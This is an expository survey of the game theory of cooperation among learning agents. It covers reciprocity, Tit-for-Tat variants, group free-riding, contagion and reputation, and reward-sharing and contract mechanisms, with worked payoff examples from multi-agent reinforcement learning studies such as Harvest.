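Much of the case for Tit-for-Tat comes from the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, and Stephens argues that biologists were too quick to treat this game as the only model of reciprocity. The standard version requires *T* + *S* < 2*R*, so two players do better by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other. Stephens's first four conditions do not require this, nor do they require mutual cooperation to be better than mutual defection, as long as helping one at a time is worthwhile. He counts five kinds of game that meet these conditions, but one of them cannot support stable reciprocity because both players would do better by always defecting.

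His example of a modified Prisoner's Dilemma has *R* = 3, *S* = 0, *T* = 7 and *P* = 1. Two Tit-for-Tat players earn 3 each per round. A player who alternates between cooperating and defecting, whatever the partner does, averages 3.5 against Tit-for-Tat and can therefore invade a population of Tit-for-Tat players. With *T* = 5, as in the standard game, the alternator would average only 2.5 and fail. In the modified game, alternators average only 2.75 against one another, so they do not take over completely. Stephens calculates that the population settles at 40 per cent alternators and 60 per cent Tit-for-Tat.

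He uses the name Cook's Dilemma, after the cooks who spoil the broth, for games in which mutual cooperation is worse than mutual defection. The bats' game comes close, because two bats gain nothing by regurgitating blood for each other at the same time. In his payoffs, two bats earn 3 each if both help or neither does, while a lone helper gets 0 and its recipient gets 7. The stable mixture is now two thirds alternators. Conditional helpers still have a place in all the games that support reciprocity, but Tit-for-Tat tends to do worse against alternators as the payoff from helping at the same time falls.

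Stephens's calculations use long-run averages, without discounting. Adding a discount factor δ to the bats' game shows when taking turns would be stable, if each bat stops helping for good after a refusal. Compared with no help at all, a bat loses 3 when it helps and gains 4 when it is helped. The bat whose turn it is to help therefore loses 3 now, gains 4 in the next round, loses 3 in the round after that, and so on. Its discounted total is (4δ − 3)/(1 − δ²), which is at least zero when δ ≥ 3/4. This threshold is *c*/*b*, the same as when both give in every round.

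Stephens's alternative models matter less for gifts of a fixed value than they do for bats. In the donation game, *T* + *S* is *b* − *c* and 2*R* is 2(*b* − *c*), so every net-positive gift satisfies the standard condition that 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and alternators cannot invade Tit-for-Tat. The alternatives become relevant when a gift's value depends on the recipient's situation, or when two simultaneous gifts interfere with each other. Zero-sum gifts resemble the bats' game in that giving together is no better than not giving. But taking turns earns each bat an average of 3.5 instead of 3, while it earns agents exchanging zero-sum gifts nothing.

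### The equilibrium in which nobody gives

If your partner never gives, whatever you do, each gift you make is a loss that brings nothing back, so your best response is never to give. The same is true for your partner if you never give. Neither agent giving is therefore an equilibrium at every δ, including those at which giving would also be stable. *Evolution of Cooperation* describes the evolutionary version, in which a population that always defects resists invasion by a lone Tit-for-Tat player, even where a Tit-for-Tat population would also resist invasion. The lone player fails because it wastes help on partners it does not yet know to be defectors.

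Many other equilibria usually lie between these two. In the exchange of gifts for restraint at δ = 0.9, any gift size from 1 to 2.7 can be sustained in equilibrium. With a gift of 1, A keeps the whole surplus of 2 and B breaks even. With a gift of 2.7, A gains 0.3 per round and B gains 1.7. The theory does not determine whether two agents would settle on a gift size, or which one.

Axelrod (1992), in *Citation Classic Commentary*, summed up his computer tournaments and mathematical analysis more optimistically. He wrote that cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge among egoists and prove stable "provided the shadow of the future is long enough". The threshold *c*/*b* supports his claim about stability. Whether cooperation emerges also depends on where the players start, and Lehmann and Keller require an initial tendency to cooperate in their model. They also consider it unclear whether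 repeated interaction leads to stable cooperation at all.

Whether giving is worthwhile can depend heavily on how likely partners are to give at the start. Let *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and suppose that a partner is either a conditional giver, which gives until it meets a refusal, or an agent that never gives. At δ = 0.9, a conditional giver earns 20 with another conditional giver and loses 1 with an agent that never gives. An agent that never gives earns 3 and 0 with the same partners. Conditional giving is therefore better if the chance of meeting a conditional giver is above 1 in 18, or about 6 per cent. At δ = 0.5, which is still well above the threshold of one third, the chance has to be above 50 per cent.

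LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, study how often cooperation evolves in the repeated donation game. Invaders with randomly chosen strategies repeatedly challenge the resident population. A strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for after the partner has cooperated and one for after the partner has defected. LaPorte and Nowak derive the average rate of cooperation as a function of the cost-to-benefit ratio, which experimenters can also vary with human players.

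Such an invader starts with a conditional strategy, but learning agents have to develop one. An agent that is still exploring at random gives as often to a partner that has refused as to one that has given, so the best response to it is never to give. In Lupu and Precup's experiments, every agent began training among nine others that were exploring at random.

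## Theory of groups: who pays for others' restraint, and who can be recognised

When only agent A benefited from agent B's restraint, A had to reward B for it or go without. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding makes the more general point that if two people can coordinate on acting together, neither can free-ride unless the other is in effect an altruist. In a larger group, several agents benefit from the same restraint, and each can benefit without giving reward if another agent gives it.

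### Ten agents and one bill

Suppose B is one of ten agents. If B shows restraint, it loses 2 apples and each of the other nine gains 0.5, a total gain of 4.5. B will not do this without compensation. An agent that covered B's whole loss would give up 2 apples to gain 0.5 and end up 1.5 worse off, so no single agent will compensate B.

If all nine agents shared the giving equally, each would give about 0.22 and end up 0.28 better off. Five agents could also give the full amount by giving 0.4 each, which would leave each of them 0.1 better off. But the four that gave nothing would each be 0.5 better off, so every agent would rather be one of those four.

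Suppose the agents meet repeatedly and give after seeing B's restraint, and B stops restraining itself for good if the gifts ever total less than 2. An agent that withholds its 0.22 saves it once and loses 0.28 in every later round. By the formula for two agents (*g* ≤ δ*v*), giving is a best response when 0.22 ≤ 0.5δ, or δ ≥ 4/9. This threshold is B's loss divided by the group's gain, 2/4.5, so splitting the gifts among nine agents does not in itself require more patience. If all ten agents were in B's position, they could do without gifts. Each would lose 2 by its own restraint and gain 4.5 from the others', and the threat of ending the arrangement would again sustain restraint when δ ≥ 4/9. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, likewise concludes that in repeated games where everybody sees everything, the patience that cooperation requires need not rise with the number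 of players.

The weak point is that B punishes all nine agents when one gift is missing. If each gift has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, at least one is missing in about 9 per cent of rounds. With 99 contributors, the figure would be 63 per cent. If B tolerated a small shortfall, an agent that expected the others to give could keep its own gift without being punished. Wolitzky reports a theorem, proved with Sugaya, about groups whose members can only be rewarded or punished together. When individual actions are noisy, 1 − δ has to shrink almost exponentially as the group grows, or the incentive to cooperate nearly disappears. Rewards and punishments aimed at individuals require far less patience.

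### Second-order free-riding

Second-order free-riding means leaving others to provide the rewards or penalties that keep a group cooperating. Most of the literature is about penalties. Price and colleagues (2002) explain that punishing a free-rider usually requires some sacrifice from the punisher, so punishment is itself a public good, and those who leave it to others should do better than those who punish. They credit the point to several earlier works, including a 1986 experiment by Yamagishi. *An individualistic approach to institution formation* (Ramalingam and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in that experiment played a public goods game and could voluntarily fund an institution that imposed sanctions. Rewarding people for providing incentives creates the same problem again, because somebody has to provide that reward too.

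One reply is that the second-order problem may be easier to solve than the first. Heckathorn (1989), in *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, found second-order cooperation surprisingly robust compared with first-order cooperation, and concluded that hypocrisy may help collective action start and continue. A hypocrite in the apple field would keep eating the last apple of every patch but contribute to rewarding others for restraint. With the numbers above, an agent gives up 0.22 by contributing and 2 by restraining itself, so it might well be willing to do the first and not the second, though the 0.22 is still a loss unless something later depends on whether it contributed.

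Another proposed solution to the problem of who takes on the burden of punishing free-riders relies on emotion. FAO's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* describes cheated people who retaliate without weighing what they themselves might lose. If free-riders expect this, free-riding may no longer be worthwhile for them, and the problem disappears. An agent whose only rewards are apples and gifts has no urge to retaliate unless its designer adds one.

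A purely self-interested agent can have a reason to punish others if future cooperation depends on its doing so. In *Sustaining Cooperation* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2020), ordinary agents choose how much to contribute, and a specialised enforcer can punish any of them at a loss to itself. If a single deviation ended cooperation for good, the enforcer would have nothing left to gain from punishing anyone. Suppose instead that the enforcer punishes the deviator, the deviator then contributes alone for one round, and everyone resumes contributing only if both have done this. The enforcer now accepts the loss because it wants the contributions to return. This arrangement supports more cooperation than permanent breakdown does, but it requires everyone to see everything that happens.

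Withholding a gift is the penalty that burdens the punisher least, because the punisher keeps what it would have given. Second-order free-riding is then no obstacle, as long as the punisher can withhold the gift from the cheater alone.

### A gift that also reaches cheaters

Lupu and Precup's gifting beam does not allow this. Suppose an agent has four others in range, three that give regularly and one that never does. It can either give 1, which is split equally so that each receives 0.25, or give nothing. The cheater therefore receives as much from this agent as the givers do, and keeps the reward that they give away.

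An agent also has to give more to reward restraint. If B is in range with three bystanders, the agent has to send 8 for B to receive 2. With all nine others in range, it would have to send 18 for a benefit of 0.5. A bystander that has just eaten the last apple of another patch also receives 2, so the gift rewards being near a restrained agent as much as it rewards restraint. The agent could wait until B is alone in the beam, but that takes time and B may move away.

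Lupu and Precup considered giving each agent an identifier, but objected that an agent would then have to learn a different gifting policy for every other agent in range. Ten agents would need 90 such policies in total, and a hundred would need 9,900. Agents would also have less experience from which to learn each policy, since in a group of a hundred only about one in 99 of an agent's encounters would be with any particular partner. If the best action depended on exactly which other agents were in range, each agent in a group of ten would have 2⁹ = 512 combinations to learn about.

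The objection is strong against learning everything separately, but conditional giving does not require that. "Give to an agent that gave last time" is a single policy. To follow it, an agent must remember one fact about each of the nine others and have a beam that can single one out. Agents would still have to discover that the remembered fact matters. Lupu and Precup themselves suggested future work on scalable ways to detect cheaters.

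Even a perfect memory of past partners is worth less in a larger group. Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, gives the reason: the chance of meeting the same individual again falls. Suppose that *N* agents pair off at random in every round to play the donation game, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, and that each permanently refuses anyone who has refused it. The weight on the next meeting with the same partner is then

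δ/((*N* − 1)(1 − δ) + δ).

At δ = 0.99 this is 0.92 with ten agents, 0.5 with a hundred and 0.09 with a thousand. As with two agents, it has to be at least *c*/*b*, which is one third here, so private grudges can sustain giving only in groups of fewer than 200.

### Lasting partners without names

Agents may not need to recognise one another. In theory, the easiest case is an agent with a single lifelong partner. All its gifts come from the same source, so it can respond to a missing one without knowing anything about the sender. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod and Hamilton, 1981) for this case. Experimenters can scramble identities between rounds to test whether people need to recognise one another.

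Partners who are free to leave make this harder. An agent could take a gift, walk away and do the same to a stranger who knows nothing of its past. Wolitzky describes a remedy in which new partners give each other nothing for the first *T* rounds, then give for as long as they stay together, and part after any refusal. A cheater then has to sit through another *T* rounds without gifts. If γ is the chance that an agent survives to the next round, and *g* is the extra payoff from cheating relative to the payoff from mutual giving, this is an equilibrium when

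γ^(*T*+1) ≤ γ − (1 − γ)*g*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, cheating earns 3 instead of 2, so *g* is 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 0.85. Giving from the first round fails the test because 0.9 exceeds 0.85, but waiting one round before giving passes it, at 0.81. Each agent then earns 90 per cent of what it would have earned under permanent giving from the first round, because it misses only the first of the ten rounds it can expect to live. Harvest agents have no obvious way to stay together like this, since any of the ten agents may wander into range.

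### Punishment by the whole community

Strangers who meet at random can also sustain cooperation if each agent gives until it sees a refusal and from then on refuses everyone. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that this can work even when each agent knows only its own experience. A single refusal spreads from partner to partner, a process economists call contagion, until nobody in the group gives and the first cheater has no one left to exploit.

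The calculation is short for four agents who pair off at random. A cheater gets 3 in the first round, after which it and its partner both refuse. In the next round, the two meet each other with probability one third. Otherwise each meets an agent that is still giving, and from then on all four refuse. The cheater therefore expects 3 × 2/3 = 2 in each round before the collapse, and cheating is worth

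3 + 2δ/(1 − δ/3),

while giving throughout is worth 2/(1 − δ). Giving is at least as good when δ is about 0.54 or more. The same calculation for ten agents, following the number of refusers from round to round, puts the threshold at about 0.68. The table compares this with private grudges, for which agents have to recognise their partners:

| Number of agents | Lowest δ with private grudges | Lowest δ with contagion |
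|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Contagion requires less patience because the cheater starts to lose gifts from others before it meets its victim again. It also scales well, because the number of refusers roughly doubles each round at first, so the time until collapse grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Wolitzky's condition for large groups is that (1 − δ) log *N* is small.

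These thresholds apply to an agent deciding whether to be the first to refuse. An agent that has just seen a refusal might prefer to keep giving for a few rounds to slow the spread of refusals, which would weaken the threat of punishment. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this by making the punishment milder, for example by letting a publicly visible random event restart cooperation from time to time.

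Mistakes are a greater danger. Kandori conceded that contagion punishes the innocent and that a little noise can bring a "complete breakdown of cooperation in the community" (quoted by Sugaya and Wolitzky). If each of ten agents refuses by accident in 1 per cent of rounds, the first accident comes after about ten rounds on average. With a thousand agents, there would be at least one in nearly every round. Ellison's restarts make contagion robust to small amounts of noise in a group of fixed size, but Wolitzky notes that the result fails if the group grows while the error rate stays the same. Lupu and Precup's agents explored at random throughout early training, so a contagious norm would have collapsed before any of them could learn it.

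A few agents that never give do even more damage than accidents. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) studies anonymous groups in which some players always take the same action. In Wolitzky's summary of the result for the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player has a small, independent chance of being a permanent defector. In a large enough group, average payoffs then fall almost to what they would be if everyone defected, however patient the other players are.

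The proof depends on what happens if an ordinary player defects permanently. To everyone else, the group looks as it would with one more permanent defector. If each of 10,000 players has a 1 per cent chance of being a permanent defector, having 101 of them is about 99 per cent as likely as having 100, so the others cannot treat the extra one as a sign that something has gone wrong. Defecting therefore barely changes how the others behave, and the ordinary player may as well do it. In a group of ten with the same 1 per cent chance, one permanent defector is only about a tenth as likely as none, so the argument is much weaker for groups the size of those in Harvest.

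Very large groups face this problem even when players can recognise their partners. Players can still rely on private grudges if each pair meets often, but Wolitzky reports that when (1 − δ)*N* is large, average payoffs again fall close to those under universal defection. Cooperation becomes possible again if partners can gossip, telling each other before they act what they think of every other member, because the information an agent receives at each meeting then grows with the group.

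### Image scoring

Reputation replaces an agent's own memory of a partner with a record that others can consult. In Nowak and Sigmund's 1998 image-scoring model, an agent's score goes up by one when it gives and down by one when it refuses. Phelps describes discriminators, the agents that use the score, as giving only to partners whose score is positive. This kind of cooperation is called indirect reciprocity because the return for a gift comes from someone other than the recipient.

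A simplified version gives the condition for it to work. Suppose that discriminators refuse only those they know to be refusers, and that they know a partner's record with probability *q*. Among discriminators, an agent that gives earns *b* − *c* per round. An agent that never gives receives *b* whenever its partner does not know its record, so it earns (1 − *q*)*b*. Giving is better when

*b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*.

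With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, a giver earns 2. An agent that never gives earns less (1.8) if partners know its record 40 per cent of the time, but more (2.1) if they know it 30 per cent of the time.

As with Tit-for-Tat, the outcome depends on the starting population. Phelps notes that in Nowak and Sigmund's model, discriminators eliminate defectors only under restrictive assumptions and only if there are enough discriminators at the start. Nowak and Sigmund also assumed a very large population, in which nobody meets the same partner twice. When Phelps modelled smaller groups, he found that private memory and public scores both persist at intermediate sizes. If most of a group relies on private memory, an agent has little to gain from building a reputation.

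### Justified refusals and standing

Image scoring brings second-order free-riding back, because a discriminator that refuses a known cheater loses a point, just as if it had refused a generous partner. Withholding a gift was supposed to punish cheaters without harming the punisher, but it damages the punisher's reputation.

In the donation game, this flaw leaves agents with no incentive to discriminate. Giving costs *c* and raises the giver's score by 1, whoever the recipient is. If the higher score is worth more than *c*, an agent should give to everyone, including cheaters. If it is worth less, the agent should give to nobody. Discriminating is a best response only if the two are equal, and in that case every other way of choosing recipients is equally good.

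Wolitzky gives the general result for records that contain only an agent's own past actions. If defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, no such record can support cooperation in a strict equilibrium, where any deviation makes the player worse off. Cooperation is possible if defecting gains less against a cooperator, though noise narrows the range of games in which it survives. The donation game is on the boundary between these two cases because the gains are equal.

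The solution is to record the circumstances of a refusal. When the rule that Wolitzky describes is applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent has a good record if, in every past meeting, both agents cooperated or both defected. Two agents with good records cooperate, and any other pair defects. An agent loses its good record if it defects against a good partner or cooperates with a bad one. Refusing a cheater therefore protects an agent's reputation, which removes the incentive to leave punishment to others.

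In the donation game, an agent with a good record earns 2 every round if it keeps giving, or 3 once and then nothing if it cheats. Giving is therefore a best response when δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for two agents, whatever the size of the group. With ten agents, contagion required a δ of at least 0.68, and private grudges 0.82.

The rule also punishes the victim when an agent with a good record cheats, because both agents lose their good records if one gives and the other refuses. Models of "standing" in evolutionary biology can avoid this by also considering the partner's record, but then every update depends on another agent's reputation, which depends on earlier updates.

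A simpler record, which does not distinguish justified defections from unjustified ones, is enough if agents can punish in a way that nobody would be tempted to use on a cooperator, such as ending the meeting so that both get less than they would from cooperating. Harvest's tagging beam is a separate action from withholding a gift, but an agent has a reason to use it on restrained and generous agents too, because tagging removes a competitor for apples.

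All these rules also assume that the record is accurate and that an agent cannot escape it. In online markets, users with bad ratings can often return under new names. Wolitzky describes a response called "dues paying", in which newcomers accept worse terms until they have established themselves, so that users lose something by starting again. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies anonymous players who can edit their own records by adding or removing signals, and finds that those with sufficiently long expected lives almost never cooperate.

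## Binding commitments to share reward

In the arrangements described so far, an agent decides whether to give when each gift is due, and it has a reason to give only if giving affects what happens later. Before play begins, agents could instead bind themselves to give. The proof that giving is strictly dominated compares giving with keeping, so it does not apply to an agent that can no longer keep the reward. The agent instead decides beforehand whether to sign the commitment.

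### How much each agent can keep

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) study agents that commit to handing over a fixed share of their future reward. In the simplest version, which they call reward exchange, each of *n* agents keeps a share *s* of what it earns and splits the rest equally among the others. If agent *i* earns *r*ᵢ, it ends up with

*s* *r*ᵢ + ((1 − *s*)/(*n* − 1)) Σ *r*ⱼ, with the sum running over all the other agents.

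A social dilemma counts as resolved here when the choices that maximise the group's total reward are dominant for every agent. This is stricter than requiring a good Nash equilibrium, because it also rules out bad equilibria. The symmetrical self-interest level, *s*\*, is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while resolving the dilemma. At exactly *s*\* an agent may be indifferent between cooperating and defecting, so the share has to be slightly smaller for it to strictly prefer cooperation.

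Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and an agent that defects on a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. After the exchange, an agent's payoffs are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 5(1 − *s*) |
| **Defect** | 5*s* | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5*s*, or *s* ≤ 0.6. Against a defector, the condition is 5(1 − *s*) ≥ 1, or *s* ≤ 0.8. Both conditions hold when *s* ≤ 0.6, so each agent must hand over at least 40 per cent of its reward. If both cooperate and hand over 40 per cent, each gives 1.2 and receives 1.2, so each still ends up with 3.

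A smaller commitment can change the agents' incentives without resolving the conflict between them. If the agents keep 70 per cent of their own reward, defecting on a cooperator earns a reward of 3.5 and cooperating with a defector earns 1.5. Each agent's best response is then to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects, so each does better when the other is the one that cooperates.

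With a temptation of 4 instead of 5, as in Leibo and colleagues' payoffs, *s*\* rises to three quarters. Willis and colleagues add that *s*\* is the same if the agents play a known number of rounds. Backward induction doesn't undermine cooperation here because cooperation is already dominant in the last round.

Reward exchange also resolves the three-agent apple game in which voluntary gifts achieved nothing. In that game, an agent that took instead of showing restraint gained 1 and lowered the earnings of each of the other two by 1. If each agent keeps a fraction *s* of its own reward and splits the rest equally between the others, an agent that takes keeps *s* of its gain and bears (1 − *s*)/2 of each loss, or 1 − *s* in total. Restraint is therefore dominant when each agent keeps less than half of its own reward.

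### Larger and less equal groups

The share that agents can keep may shrink quickly as the group grows. In one of Willis and colleagues' games, an agent gains 1 by defecting, while cooperating gives the others a total of 3, split equally among them. With *n* agents, *s*\* is 3/(*n* + 2), or 75 per cent with two agents, 25 per cent with ten and about 3 per cent with a hundred. The total benefit of cooperating stays at 3 but is spread over more agents, each of which returns only a small part of its reward to the cooperator.

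Agents can keep more of their reward if only a few others affect them and they share only with those few. Suppose the agents stand in a circle and each one's cooperation is worth 3 to one neighbour. Each agent can then keep three quarters of its reward and give a quarter to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it, however large the circle is. If each agent instead affects everyone, with the effect halving at each step of distance, each can still keep at least three sevenths in a circle of any size by giving two sevenths to each of its two nearest neighbours. In an apple field where the same agents stay near the same patch, they might likewise need to share only with those nearby.

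For irregular games, Willis and colleagues find the best set of shares with a linear program, a standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. In a three-agent example with no pattern to its payoffs, each agent could keep 36 per cent under equal sharing and 49 per cent under tailored shares. The program checks every combination of the agents' choices, so its running time roughly triples with each extra agent and reached 86 seconds with 17 agents.

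Unequal agents raise a question of fairness. Willis and colleagues triple one player's rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so that mutual cooperation earns it 9 and its partner 3. If the shares are set to make the smaller kept share as large as possible, each player keeps half of its reward and both end up with 6. The richer player still does better than the 3 it would get under mutual defection, but it might well object to the split. Other shares also make cooperation dominant. For example, if the richer player keeps 60 per cent of its reward and the poorer one keeps 40 per cent, they end up with 7.2 and 4.8.

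Equal shares also fail when the best outcome requires agents to do different things. In another of their games, the total is highest if exactly two of three agents cooperate. Equal sharing can make all three of these outcomes equilibria, but it doesn't determine which agent should defect. The agents have to choose the roles in advance and set unequal shares to match.

### What learning agents do under an exchange

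*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated the threshold for agents that learn by trial and error. One of its three simulated worlds is Commons Harvest, an apple field with up to seven agents. Without sharing reward, groups of two to four kept the apples growing, but groups of five to seven soon ate them all. The researchers then continued training policies that had been trained to be selfish, while lowering the share of its own reward that each agent kept.

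In one of the two worlds with seven agents, the group's total reward averaged 295 when agents kept 33 per cent of their own reward and 540 when they kept 29 per cent. Sharing more brought no improvement (510 at 25 per cent). At 29 per cent, an agent receives about 12 per cent of each other agent's reward, so its own reward counts two and a half times as much to it as another's. The averages come from only five training runs, and the runs at 33 per cent differed widely.

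The agents start from selfish policies, so this is a demanding test of whether bound agents will learn to cooperate. It doesn't show whether they would bind themselves, because the researchers imposed the exchange.

### Whether signing is a best response

Suppose the agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma above can sign an agreement to exchange reward, which takes effect only if both sign. If the other agent signs, an agent gets 3 by signing, because both then cooperate, and 1 by refusing, because both then defect. If the other agent refuses, signing changes nothing. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing and sometimes better. The same holds in a larger group if the agreement takes effect only when everyone signs and every agent would earn more with it than without it.

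Nobody signing is also an equilibrium, because an agent that expects another to refuse is indifferent between signing and refusing. The agents can avoid this by signing one at a time, in view of everyone. The last agent then decides whether the deal takes effect, so it signs. The earlier agents can predict this, so they sign too.

Signing a deal may not be a best response for an agent that expects to do well without one. Willis and colleagues give the example of Chicken, a game in which the best response to a cooperator is to defect and the best response to a defector is to cooperate. An agent that expects its partner to cooperate anyway can defect and earn 4, whereas the deal would give it 3.

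Free-riding returns if some of the agents can go ahead without the rest. Take three agents in the game where defecting gains an agent 1 and cooperating gives each of the others 1.5. Two agents can make cooperation dominant between themselves by keeping 60 per cent of their rewards or less. The payoffs then depend on how many sign:

| Agents that sign | Each signer earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
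| None | – | 1 |
| Two | 1.5 | 4 |
| Three | 3 | – |

If the other two will sign regardless, the third earns 4 by staying out and 3 by joining. The pair still signs, because it gets 1.5 with a deal and only 1 without one. All three signing is therefore no longer an equilibrium, since each agent would earn the most by being the one that stays out.

With ten agents in the same kind of game, each cooperator gives a third of a unit to each of the other nine. Five signers would earn 1.33 each, which is more than the 1 they would earn if everyone defected, but four signers would earn only 1 each. If groups form only when their members gain, exactly five of the ten agents sign and cooperate. A signer that left would earn less, because the deal would collapse and everyone would defect. The agents that don't sign earn 2.67 each, twice as much as the signers, and one that joined would earn only 1.67.

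A rule that every agent must sign a deal for it to take effect prevents agents from staying out only if they can stick to the rule. With three agents, two willing agents would have to reject a smaller deal that benefits them both, because otherwise the third has no reason to join. The rule is itself a commitment, so the agents need some way to commit to it before they can rely on it.

### When two players promise each other payments

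Agents could also bind themselves individually, without anyone else's consent. In Jackson and Wilkie's *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (a 2002 working paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2005), all players simultaneously make binding promises of payments that depend on what the players then do. The players know all the payoffs, and contracts cost nothing to write. Many economists would expect such players to reach the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total payoff.

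Their main example is a public good for two people. The first contribution is worth 4 to each person and the second is worth 3, while contributing costs the contributor 5:

| | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Do not contribute** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

If each person promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, neither gains by holding back, and both can contribute and end up with 2 each. But these promises are not best responses to each other.

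Suppose Ann expects Bob to promise her 2 for contributing. She could promise Bob 1.1 for every contribution, whether he makes it or she does. Contributing would then bring her 2 from Bob but cost her 1.1 in payments to him, on top of the cost of contributing, so she will not contribute. Bob knows this. If he contributes alone, he gets −1 from the public good and 1.1 from Ann. That leaves him with 0.1, which is better than the 0 he would get if neither contributed, so he contributes. Ann gets 2.9 instead of 2, and their total falls from 4 to 3.

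Jackson and Wilkie show that this problem is unavoidable in the example. What a player could secure if it alone made promises is what they call its solo payoff. A player can still secure this payoff when the other also makes promises, because it can cancel any promised payment by promising the same amount back. Each player's solo payoff in the example is 3, so an equilibrium with definite promises would have to give the two players at least 6 in total. No outcome gives them more than 4, so no such equilibrium exists. In equilibrium the players choose their promises at random, and the result is inefficient.

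Mutual cooperation fails the same condition in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. A player can defect and pay its partner just over 1 to cooperate, which leaves it with almost 4. The two players would therefore need 8 between them, but mutual cooperation yields only 6. If the temptation is 4 instead of 5, the solo payoff is 3, which is what each player gets from mutual cooperation. Cooperation then also meets Jackson and Wilkie's full condition, and the players can support it by each promising to pay 1 for defecting on a cooperator. A fairly small difference in the payoffs can therefore determine whether promises work.

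Restricting what players can promise can lead to more efficient outcomes. Earlier economists had found efficient outcomes in public-goods games because they allowed players to reward only each other's contributions, which rules out Ann's promise to make payments tied to her own contribution. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that two players who take turns making offers can sustain more efficient outcomes than players who announce their offers together. Jackson and Wilkie also find outcomes closer to efficiency with three or more players.

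### One proposer and a veto

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let learning agents make contracts with one another. One agent proposes a contract that sets payments between the agents for each combination of situation and actions, and may include a payment on signing. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it. Like zero-sum gifts, the payments always sum to zero, but the agents agree to them before they act.

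They prove that every subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts gives the group its highest possible total reward. The theorem assumes that a single agent proposes contracts, any agent can veto them, and all agents observe everything. The range of possible contracts must also be rich enough, with payments large enough to deter any departure from the best plan.

The proof starts from the fact that each of the other agents can veto the contract, and will do so if it expects less than it would get without one. The most the proposer can earn is therefore the highest possible total minus what the others would get without a contract. A contract that punishes every departure from the best plan, and charges the others for signing, gives the proposer exactly this amount. Because the proposer receives everything above the others' minimum, it wants to maximize the total.

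In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the proposer could offer a contract under which a defector pays a cooperator 2.5 and the partner pays the proposer 2 on signing. Both then cooperate, and the proposer ends up with 5 and the partner with 1. The partner would also get 1 without a contract, so it is indifferent and signing is a best response. If it refused, the proposer could get it to sign by asking for slightly less than 2, but an amount even closer to 2 would always be better for the proposer. The proposer would then have no best offer, so refusing the original contract cannot be part of an equilibrium.

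Jackson and Wilkie's players can only promise to pay others, whereas a proposer here can also charge its partner for signing the contract. In this game, a player who can only promise payments gets close to 4 by defecting while paying its partner to cooperate, for a combined total of 5. A proposer who can charge for the deal gets 5 from a total of 6, so it prefers the efficient outcome. This result requires a single proposer. Christoffersen and colleagues show that with two or more, an agent may use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting someone else's, and the group can end up below its best total. Limiting the payments would make the division fairer but might lower the total.

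They tested contracts with groups of two, four and eight agents. In Harvest, the contract made an agent transfer reward to the others when it ate an apple with fewer than four apples nearby. In Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river, the contract made the others give reward to the agent that cleaned. They compared contracts with gifts, with agents trained separately to maximise their own reward, and with a single controller trained to maximise the group's total.

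In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents with contracts reached the best possible total reward at all three group sizes, while agents with gifts did not, even though they could give after seeing what the others had done. In the larger worlds, ordinary training with contracts often failed because the agents settled on poor contracts before they had learned how to act under good ones. The researchers therefore trained the agents under randomly chosen contracts first, then let them learn which to propose and accept. With this method, contracts produced at least as much total reward as the single controller in every case except Harvest with two agents, who had enough room to stay out of each other's way and did best with no contract.

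These results support the claim that good contracts change what agents do, but they are weaker evidence that every agent would sign. To make learning easier, the researchers counted the consent of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer during the signing phase, even in groups of eight. They also designed the contracts by hand, so the agents chose only the size of the payment. The single controller is an imperfect benchmark because the number of joint actions it must learn about grows exponentially with the size of the group.

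More recent work varies the procedure. *History Matters* (2026) trained two agents that took turns being able to help each other over 20 steps. Both learned to refuse without money transfers, but with them each helped on all ten of its turns. However, with only two agents, neither could leave the payment to a third. In *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for language-model agents, each agent drafts a contract and approval voting selects one, instead of a single agent proposing it.

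### What enforcement requires

Willis and colleagues do not specify how the commitments would be enforced, but they suggest several possibilities, including courts, blockchain programs that pay out automatically, and agents that submit their own code for the others to inspect. Any enforcement mechanism has to measure each agent's reward and transfer part of it, which requires a currency that all the agents value equally, but it does not have to judge the agents' actions. They also suggest reputation, but an agent that keeps its promises only to protect its reputation is still playing the repeated games of the previous sections, which require patience and memory.

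The promises Jackson and Wilkie study depend on players' actions, so a court or other third party has to observe what every player did. They concede that a court might not enforce a promise that depends only on the promiser's own action, because the other party has given nothing in return. They think players could find a way around this problem.

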